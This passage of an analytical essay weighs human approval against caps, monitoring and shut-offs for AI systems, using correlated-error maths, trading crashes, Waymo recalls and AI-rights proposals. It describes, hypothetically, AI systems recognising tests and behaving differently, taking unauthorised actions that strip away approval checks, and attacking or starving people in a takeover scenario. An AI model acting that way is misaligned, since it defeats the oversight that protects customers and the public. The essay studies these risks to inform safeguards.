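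The causes are in dispute. Officials involved in the investigation told reporters about several failures. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed it that way, although satellite images had for years shown walls separating it from the base. An analyst recorded the changes as early as 2019, but in a system that did not update that database. The pressure to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day left little time to recheck them, and Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. The officials also said that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information.

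Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Former military officials quoted in Military Times blamed the people who had failed to keep the records current, not AI. The error probably started in a human record, but reliance on the software may still have been one reason nobody caught it.

Staff cuts may also have mattered. The Los Angeles Times reports that the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the school before the strike. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, but the team's normal work included mapping the civilians around a target, which would have given it information from outside the faulty database. Officers who all relied on the same wrong entry could have approved the target in good faith, however many of them checked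 it.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies. An automated check that compares several sources could well catch more errors of this kind than an officer who has a minute to approve each target.

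## Counting errors that come fast or are shared by many copies

The formula for a reviewer's error rate gives only an average, so it can't show the danger of errors that happen together, as the officers' errors may have at Minab. If a shop replaces many clerks with one agent, the average error rate may stay the same while the worst day becomes far worse.

Suppose 100 clerks each decide 100 claims a day. Each clerk usually gets about one claim wrong, but on one day in a hundred misreads a rule and gets all 100 wrong. Together they average about 200 errors a day. If they misread rules independently, six or more will do so on the same day only about once in five years, causing roughly 700 errors that day. Now suppose one AI agent with the same error pattern replaces them all. It also averages about 200 errors a day, but it gets about 100 claims wrong on most days and all 10,000 wrong on three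 or four days a year.

The general formula uses the correlation between errors, *r*. It is 0 if an error on one claim says nothing about the next, and 1 if all the claims are always right or wrong together. For *n* claims that each go wrong with probability *p*, the variance of the number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The part before the bracket is the variance when errors are independent. The bracket adds the variation that each claim shares with the *n* − 1 others. For 10,000 claims a day with a 2% error rate, independent errors have a standard deviation of 14, so there are between 170 and 230 errors on nearly every day. If *r* is 0.1, the bracket is about 1,001 and the standard deviation rises to about 443. Even an *r* of 0.001, which would be hard to detect, raises the standard deviation from 14 to 46. For the agent with one disastrous day in a hundred, *r* is about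 0.5.

A standard deviation of 443 around an average of 200 implies a lopsided pattern. The number of errors can't fall below zero, so most days must be better than average and a few must be far worse.

At a fixed $50 per error, the shop would lose $10,000 a day in the long run with either the clerks or the agent, and it could ignore the difference between them. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. A shop with $300,000 in the bank can keep trading through ordinary days, but 10,000 errors would cost it $500,000 at once. Shared errors also make trials misleading. A 30-day trial of the agent has a 74% chance of missing the bad day, and the shop would then conclude that the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, half the true rate.

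### Approving each decision or watching the total

If the agent works around the clock and someone stops it after the first hour of a bad day, about 417 claims go wrong instead of 10,000. The table compares this with the careful clerk from the earlier example, who catches half of the agent's errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Errors on an ordinary day | Errors on a bad day | Average per day |
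|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 101 | 10,000 | 200 |
| The clerk approves every decision | 100 | 5,000 | 149 |
| A supervisor stops the agent after an hour | 101 | 417 | 104 |

The supervisor prevents more errors than the clerk without reading any claims. This comparison slightly understates what a clerk would catch, since a clerk would probably report a problem after a hundred absurd decisions in a row. But approving 10,000 claims takes many clerks, and each of them might attribute a morning of strange decisions to chance.

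The supervisor does need a sign that something is wrong. If the agent usually pays 80% of claims, a fault that reversed every decision would cut that to 20%, and a simple count would reveal it within minutes. If the agent usually pays half, the same fault would leave the share unchanged, and the supervisor would have to rely on complaints or on test claims with known answers. The count also wouldn't reveal a fault that is the same every day, such as refusing honest claims written in broken English, though a clerk reading those claims might notice it.

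### Two failures in the stock market

Stock exchanges dealt with fast automated errors long before language models existed. The programs in the two best-known cases followed simple rules and had no goals of their own.

On 6 May 2010, US markets were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth over $4 billion, as the futures regulator Bart Chilton recounted in *Crash Cart* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A program with this rule sells faster when trading volume rises, as it does in a panic.

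PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* says the index fell about 3% in four minutes. The disruption spread to other markets within minutes. US shares lost $862 billion in value in 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg data cited by ForexLive (2010).

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule in the exchange's software stopped the fall by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased after the pause, buyers came back and prices began to recover. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. Presumably the firm could have switched it off earlier, but the market recovered anyway because the pause gave everyone else time to react. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. That June, regulators approved a rule that halts trading in a share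 for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

The traders in the flash crash responded to the same falling prices, and each sale pushed prices down further. They were not all running copies of one program, so errors can become correlated through a market even when the systems in it have different designs.

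The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the trouble at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, to a faulty software installation. Knight used eight servers to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to market. In July 2012 a technician put new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a signal meant to start the new code started the old code on that server. The old code no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded, so it went on sending orders.

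Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but they didn't usually read such messages. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when the market was busy. Knight built up positions worth about $6.65 billion in total, so at the average pace it would have passed $2 million in about a second.

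The staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code too. The losses stopped growing only when Knight stopped sending orders.

Having a person approve each of the 212 customer orders would not have prevented the disaster, because the orders were genuine. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have averted it. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have contained the damage. Knight's staff had some of the information that Wiener thought an operator needs, but nobody had told them when to disconnect the system.

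### The modern argument from speed

The harm a fault does before anyone stops it is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time people take to notice and act. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* applies this idea to society. It compares the problem to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes do nothing until the driver reacts. The argument has four premises.

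1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in technology and society.
2. Faster changes leave people less able to control events, because they need time to notice problems and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people have a negligible part in them.
4. If people are not involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad for them.

AI Impacts distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, developers may build new systems faster than earlier technologies were built, or AI may speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons. Society may also change faster as a result. Knight's loss is evidence only about the first kind. It supports the second premise quite well for a single firm, but gives little evidence about whether a whole society could lose control in this way.

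One counterargument is that AI will also make it faster to detect risks and respond to them. The five-second pause in 2010 is a good example, since no human supervisor could have timed it. But the exchange had chosen the trigger beforehand, and a price is easy to measure. A threshold for automatically pausing AI research or weapons development would be much harder to set. AI Impacts also lists the objection that deliberate steering may contribute little to a civilisation's survival. That objection is less convincing for irreversible harm, such as a missile strike, than for the flash crash, after which exchanges could cancel thousands of trades.

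### Thousands of cars with the same driver

Waymo's low average injury rate comes from a fleet of cars that run the same software, so a fault in one release can affect all of them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes a fault that was in all 3,067 cars. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they might be in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

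This error built up over weeks, not minutes. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, so Waymo caught the fault by watching the total, much as the supervisor in the refund example would. It sent a fix to every car between 5 and 17 November. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted a quicker remedy but could not stop the cars itself. It asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

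In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's fix had failed, because most of the violations came after the company installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

At least one later violation had a human in the loop. According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. It was the first vehicle to stop, and five others also passed the bus illegally.

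Human checks can also fail when many self-driving cars request them at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses and darkened traffic lights across much of the city, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams.

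Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests for help a minute. They can cope with five requests a minute from the company's cars. If a power cut raises this to 50, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request will wait half an hour. The company had enough workers for requests that came at different times, but not for a power cut in which many cars needed help at once.

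Cars also blocked one another. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo ended the problem by pausing the service that evening and directing the cars to pull over and park. As a lasting fix, it gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This gave them more autonomy, because the human check had become the weak point. That seems sensible for dark traffic lights, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the streets after an earthquake or a flood.

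Errors in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered the same closed stretch of a freeway near Burlingame, California, even though the company had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The state barred Waymo's cars from all California freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A single order was enough to stop the whole fleet from repeating the mistake, which no regulator could do with every human driver who misreads traffic cones.

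### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A shop that uses several AI models from different companies may still get shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, focusing on cases where two models were both wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On another, with up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

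As expected, models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. More surprisingly, more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may explain part of this, because good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted jobs with their own ratings.

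Later studies also find shared errors, though of very different sizes.

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not identify which. Weaker models also had a vote, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.
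- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculations. The correlation between any two models' successes and failures ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so they shared only some of their failures.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This probably overstates the problem. If three good forecasters all give a coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will correlate perfectly, though none of them has made a mistake.

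Copies of the same model make even more similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between the errors of two copies averaged 0.68. The equivalent number of independent forecasters is the number of copies divided by the bracket in the variance formula. For ten copies, that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4.

These numbers describe systems that answer the same question. They don't measure how errors on different refund claims correlate, which depends more on things like faulty updates. But they matter a lot to a shop that wants a second model to check the first. Suppose both get 2% of claims wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4 claims in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 102, so the second model misses about half of the first one's 200 errors. Kim and colleagues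 observed this when they had models grade other models. The graders gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how independent a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. Shared errors are also a reason to keep some human reviewers. A clerk with worse judgement than the second model might still catch errors that both models make, if the clerk's own errors are different.

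### Many firms relying on one model

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many firms using the same algorithm. The usual example is hiring. If one employer undervalues a good applicant, another may not, but if all employers use the same model, they all make the same mistake. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that welfare can fall even when the shared algorithm is better than every alternative the firms have.

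Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter, and 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. That is far fewer than with one shared model but far more than with random ranking. Random ranking is a poor ideal, though, because sensible employers should agree that some applicants cannot do the job.

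Evidence from actual hiring is less alarming so far. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from the vendor pymetrics and found that different employers sometimes used the same model. Sharing a model had a limited effect because very few applicants applied to more than one of those employers. The effect could grow if a few models came to dominate hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting people out altogether, and warn against a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. Raghavan is also one of the two researchers behind the 2021 result. Other researchers, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about the same number of people and those who get offers have more of them to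 choose from. Monoculture may therefore change who gets the jobs without reducing the number of jobs, though a good applicant whom the model always undervalues is still harmed.

### People err together too

People's errors are also correlated, so *r* should not be set at zero for them. Investors panic together, and five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin along with the Waymo car. A hundred clerks who learned a rule from the same faulty manual will all misapply it, even if they are otherwise independent. A fair comparison therefore needs *r* for people as well as for the system, and hardly anyone has measured both on the same job.

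The limited evidence suggests that people's choices vary more than language models' do. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which players could earn more by choosing differently from one another. The human players did so, while the language models' choices stayed as similar as before. But incentives and rules can affect how long models keep agreeing. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the models largely agreed on the first day, and whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions.

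Shared software also has an advantage over clerks, because one repair can reach every copy. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road, and the same day the company sent an interim update to all 3,791 affected cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), whereas nobody could retrain that many human drivers in a day. However, CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the repair was evidently not enough.

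A repair applied to every copy can also break them all, as happened when Knight's staff changed the seven healthy servers. A shop can limit this risk by trying each update on a small share of claims first. If the new version handles 5% of the 10,000 claims on its first day, a fault that makes every decision wrong will affect 500 customers, and the shop can switch back to the old version.

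## Checking whether what restrains people also restrains AI systems

Every day people drive, cook for strangers and handle other people's money without anybody approving each action. Their aims constantly conflict. A clerk would like more pay for less work, the shop's owner would like the opposite, and a customer may want a refund for a coat she has already worn. Yet society mostly works. The reply that people also act without supervision can therefore be made stronger. If society can cope with millions of unsupervised people whose goals diverge, perhaps it can also cope with AI systems whose goals don't exactly match people's. That depends on what restrains people, and on how much of it also restrains AI systems.

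### Punishment and liability

Punishment deters people when they expect to lose more than they would gain. If a clerk could steal an amount *G*, would get caught with probability *q* and would then lose *L*, the threat works when

*G* < *qL*.

Suppose the clerk could steal $3,000 with a 20% chance of getting caught. If caught, she would lose a job and a reputation worth $100,000 to her. Her expected loss is $20,000, which is more than she would gain by stealing.

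An AI system that weighed its own future in this way might have much less to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are property under present law. A company that owns a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The first system can therefore expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it even if it breaks no rules. If the chance of that is 90%, only a tenth of *L* remains at stake. With the clerk's numbers, the expected loss falls to $2,000, which is less than the $3,000 gain.

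A fine wouldn't deter the refund agent, since it owns nothing to pay with. The shop pays for the agent's mistakes, as it would for a clerk's, so it has a reason to choose a better agent or cap refunds. Making the shop pay works as long as it can afford the damage. Suppose a shop has $300,000, and a $40,000 safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 million disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, but the shop can't lose more than its $300,000, so its own expected saving is only $3,000 and it won't buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer liable for the full $5 million would charge less to shops that had the safeguard.

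Some systems may have no owner whom a victim can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests attaching a specific set of obligations to the AI system itself, so that people can direct claims at it. Those obligations would help a victim only if they were backed by money, such as a deposit that a court could seize. Even then, compensation would not close the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow, because nobody would be to blame.

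### Reputation and competition

People also behave well because others will hear about it if they don't. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued in *Order Without Law* that neighbours in small, close-knit communities settle disputes mostly through informal norms and reputation. Salib and Goldstein discuss his work but doubt that norms and reputation would be enough in an economy full of AI systems, where most dealings would be between strangers. AI Impacts is more hopeful, and suggests that people could handle AI systems much as they handle companies, by keeping track of which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users.

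Reputation seems to carry over from people to AI systems better than punishment does. A million customers' experience of one agent is evidence about every copy of it, whereas a complaint about one clerk is weak evidence about the next. But an update can change the agent's behaviour overnight without changing its name, leaving that record out of date. A discredited system can also come back under a new name, which is much harder for a person to do.

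Competition mainly protects whoever chooses. A shop chooses its AI refund agent, and if the agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who write in broken English, the shop saves money. Those customers will go elsewhere only if they realise what happened and have a better option.

### Limited strength, time and lifespan

A dishonest clerk can cheat only the customers who come to one desk, has to sleep, and eventually retires, and even a tyrant dies. An AI system doesn't tire or age, and anybody with its files and enough chips can run another thousand copies. Salib and Goldstein favour some legal rights for AI systems, but not a right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber people.

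Chips, electricity and permissions limit what an AI system can do, but its owner can often raise these limits cheaply. To go from 100 refund claims a day to 10,000, the shop once had to find, train and pay 99 more clerks, any of whom might have noticed a bad rule. With an AI agent, it may only have to rent more computing power. The natural limits on a person mostly don't restrain an AI system, so somebody has to set artificial ones, such as a daily cap on total refunds.

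### Shared motives

Most clerks wouldn't rob a customer even if they were certain to get away with it. Nearly everyone has some pity and some sense of fairness, partly from biology and partly from upbringing, and people can guess at one another's motives because their own are similar. If a rule would make a clerk refuse a widow returning her dead husband's unworn shoes a day after the deadline, the clerk will probably ask the manager.

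An AI model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then trained it towards the behaviour they wanted, so it may well flag the widow's claim too. But the shop has less reason to expect this than it would with a person. A person's decent behaviour in ten situations is good evidence about the eleventh, because the shop knows roughly what people are like. A model's ten good answers could have come from something quite unlike pity, which might not extend to a case unlike any in its training. Nobody yet knows how well training substitutes for shared motives, and models sometimes break rules they were trained to follow.

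### The need for other people's help

Anyone who wants to do harm on a large scale usually needs help. Suppose a dishonest manager needs 20 clerks to help cheat customers, and each would refuse with probability 10%, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the manager needs only two clerks, the chance is 81%. If 20 copies of one AI agent do the work and all respond in the same way, it is 90%. Real clerks tend to conform to what others do, so 12% is too low.

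Identical responses can also be an advantage. A developer could train the agent to refuse such schemes 99% of the time, which would make it far more reliable than most groups of clerks. But the manager could reword the request and try again as often as he liked, and the agent would not remember the earlier attempts. Whoever controls the training also determines what the copies refuse, so the training offers little protection if that person is also giving the orders.

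Flint (2021) argues in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* that every powerful system so far has had humans among its parts. If everyone who works in the courts stayed at home, nobody would deliver a summons. Google's search engine answers each query without human help, but it would stop working without the people who maintain its data centres and power supply. A Mars rover can do a few things alone, but it affects the future only through the people who use its data. AI may produce the first powerful systems that don't need people.

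Flint does not assume that these systems would have goals of their own. People can improve machines by trial and error but have never been able to improve human minds this way. Once a powerful system has no human parts, its owners can keep improving all of it and so gain power quickly. Flint worries about this because past increases in human power have tended to raise the risk of catastrophe.

The best objection is that, as Flint concedes in the essay, the people inside a system generally can't influence it or shut it down, so it isn't obvious what anyone loses when they go. Part of the answer is that people can do together what none of them can do alone, as strikes and mutinies show. But the objection does show that needing people somewhere isn't enough to restrain a system. The refund agent depends on electricians at a power station who will never hear which claims it refuses. People restrain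 a system when they know what it is doing and can withhold something it needs.

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to the economy, culture and the state. These institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, take part and pay taxes. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers than one that relies on income tax. Workers who lose their wages also lose some of the political influence they might have used to protect themselves, so losses in one area can lead to losses in another even if no AI system rebels.

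Probably the best objection comes from Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People will still own capital when their labour has no value. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If they do, competition between copies may push their wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax the rest. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson doesn't see why such a small group would fail to cooperate. If developers learn how to make AI systems do what people want, he guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

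This is a serious problem for the claim that all humans would lose power, but it should not reassure people who own no capital. Davidson accepts that a small fraction of people might end up with most of the wealth. He also suggests that even the truthful advisers could fail if people preferred assistants that flatter them and those who insisted on truthful ones held a shrinking share of the economy.

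Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, where every feedback makes matters worse. In history, people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. California's order keeping Waymo off its freeways is a small example. But some of this opposition will get weaker the longer people wait, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička doesn't promise a safe outcome either, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious upheaval.

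*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different doubt, about whether institutions today serve people as well as the argument assumes. If they don't, people have less to lose, but they also have fewer ways to correct a mistake.

### Law and trade

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for somewhere they could prosper without fear of robbery, and few would choose by how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should judge robots the same way. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, exactly what they want matters little. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be more like retirees abroad, who have few skills to sell but can live comfortably if the locals respect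 their property. This works, he says, if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

That condition is doubtful. Settlers in many colonies enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture at the University of Oxford, argued that people value law because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, and that AI systems without these limits have less reason to value it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?* adds that an AI system that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than one that only traded with them.

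Salib and Goldstein try to give AI systems a reason to respect the law. They have in mind future systems that plan far ahead, have their own goals and could do serious damage. Such a system and its owner are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein would let these systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem, because people could take it away whenever that suited them. With contract rights, a system could sell a vaccine formula in return for computing power. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and the prospect of many more would give both sides something to lose. Punishment could then work too, because *L* would no longer be close to zero.

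In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is worth 40% to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. But the terms depend on strength. If the AI side would win 95% of the time and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, war is worth about 94% to the AI side and 5% to people. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it would leave people with at most about 6%.

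People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, an AI system short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, and save its chips for more valuable work. The argument would fail if the system were short of energy, because people need energy to live, and the system would do better to take the power supply and let them starve.

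Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system would lose its incentive to cooperate if it could win a conflict with almost no losses, or had no use for human work. This is the best objection to their scheme, because people would need protection most at that point. They answer that withholding rights from such a system would not save anyone either, and that rights would help with moderately powerful systems. However, property could help a moderately powerful system become an overwhelming one by paying for chips and research. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on not using wealth in dangerous ways, but someone would have to enforce that condition against a rich and capable opponent. Letting AI systems own property also undermines Davidson's reassurance that income will go to people because only people own capital.

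Rights might also make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against one another and can allow a shutdown after a fair procedure. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanently harming it. The second point seems more useful in an emergency, because a system that failed as fast as Knight Capital's would leave no time for a hearing. A court would have to let people pause the system first and hear its case later.

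*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should have inalienable ownership of their computing resources and their weights, the learned numbers that determine how they behave. It predicts that the systems would keep to the bargain partly because the bargain would protect them from one another. But people would then need a system's permission to retrain it or restore an earlier version, so they would lose one of their main advantages over AI systems.

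### What people can do to AI systems but not to one another

A shop can test a refund agent on 10,000 old claims before it handles a real one, whereas a clerk might get an hour's interview. If the agent gets them all right, the shop can be 95% confident that its error rate on claims of that kind is below about 0.03%, and the result applies to every copy of the agent. The shop can also submit each claim twice, once in fluent English and once in broken English. A clerk would notice the repetition, but an agent that starts afresh with each claim cannot. If the agent refuses 3% of the fluent claims and 9% of those in broken English, the shop has found that the wording affects its decisions before any customer is harmed.

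After launch, the shop can record everything the agent reads and does, which few employees would tolerate. It can also undo a bad update, which it couldn't do with an employee, though this won't recover money already paid out. The main weakness of these measures is that real claims may differ from the test claims, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently.

*The red flag for AI?* argues that testing before use, live monitoring and automatic shut-offs control repeated errors better than having a person review every decision. It compares such review to an 1865 rule that held cars to walking speed. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models by outside experts, similar to the testing of aeroplanes, and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release (Public TV, 2026).

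Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary institutions to keep control of AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They treat human approval as only one form of control, alongside others such as auditing, circuit breakers and giving a system only the permissions its task requires. The automatic trading pause that ended the flash crash of 2010 supports their view. Narayanan also told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that bottlenecks in putting AI to use would spread its effects over decades, giving institutions time to adapt.

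*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it does not follow that AI is normal. A technology can spread slowly and still be hard to control in ways that electricity never was, because a power grid does not look for ways around its circuit breakers. Extra time also helps only if people use it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or making society better at withstanding failures, but they also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

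In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan himself said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. He wasn't very worried about that, though he acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in AI research itself. Anyone who thinks such a discontinuity is likely in the next few years has much less reason to rely on ordinary institutions.

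### Corporations as a test case

Companies already have several features that people fear in AI systems. They can outlive their founders, act in thousands of places at once, and pursue profit even when the public would prefer clean air. The law nonetheless lets them own property and make contracts, which Salib and Goldstein cite as a precedent for AI systems. Courts, regulators, competitors and employees keep most companies' behavior tolerable. Cruise, for example, faced such restraints after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

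These restraints sometimes fail badly. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Employees had built the software, and their consciences did not stop the company from selling the cars. The scheme became public in 2015, after outside researchers measured what the cars emitted on the road. In this case, independent measurement was a better check than having people inside the company.

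A company might soon need very few people. The table compares an ordinary company with one whose owner has replaced all its staff with AI agents.

| Restraint | Company with 1,000 employees | Company with one owner and many AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment and liability | Courts can fine the company, jail managers and question staff | Courts can fine the company and jail the owner, but must rely on logs instead of witnesses |
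| Reputation and competition | Customers and employees can leave | Only customers can leave |
| Limited strength and time | Growing means hiring and training people | Growing means renting more chips |
| Shared motives | Employees have consciences of their own | What the agents object to depends on their training |
| Need for cooperation | Many employees must go along with a plan | The owner needs only outsiders, such as a bank and an AI provider |

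As a company employs fewer people, it loses most of its internal restraints but keeps most of the external ones. The example of corporations therefore gives weaker support to the reply from human autonomy as this happens. Regulators could partly replace the lost restraints by requiring companies to keep logs that the owner cannot alter. The AI provider could also refuse to serve a company it caught cheating people. But the provider would have to notice one dishonest customer among millions, and it may have few employees itself.

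Governments are a harder case, because often no outside court can force a government to obey the law. Citizens rely partly on officials and soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US government should need Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk ways. This would give Congress one chance to refuse at the start, in place of the many chances officials have while they do the work. Congress would also need a way to withdraw its approval later, to match a soldier's ability to refuse an order on any day of a war.

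## Judging systems that may act against their instructions

A clerk can reject a refund only if the agent submits it, and a cap limits only the payments that pass through the payment software. Both safeguards depend on the agent following the procedures the shop has set up. The autonomy the shop grants is what the agent may do without asking. An unauthorised action is one that nobody permitted, such as removing large payments from the list of actions that need approval. Even an agent on the strictest setting could take such an action if it had the ability and its goals led it to.

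The earlier formula for harm covered only permitted decisions. Adding unauthorised actions gives

harm = *N* × *d* × *h* × (1 − *c*) + *u* × *v* × *K*.

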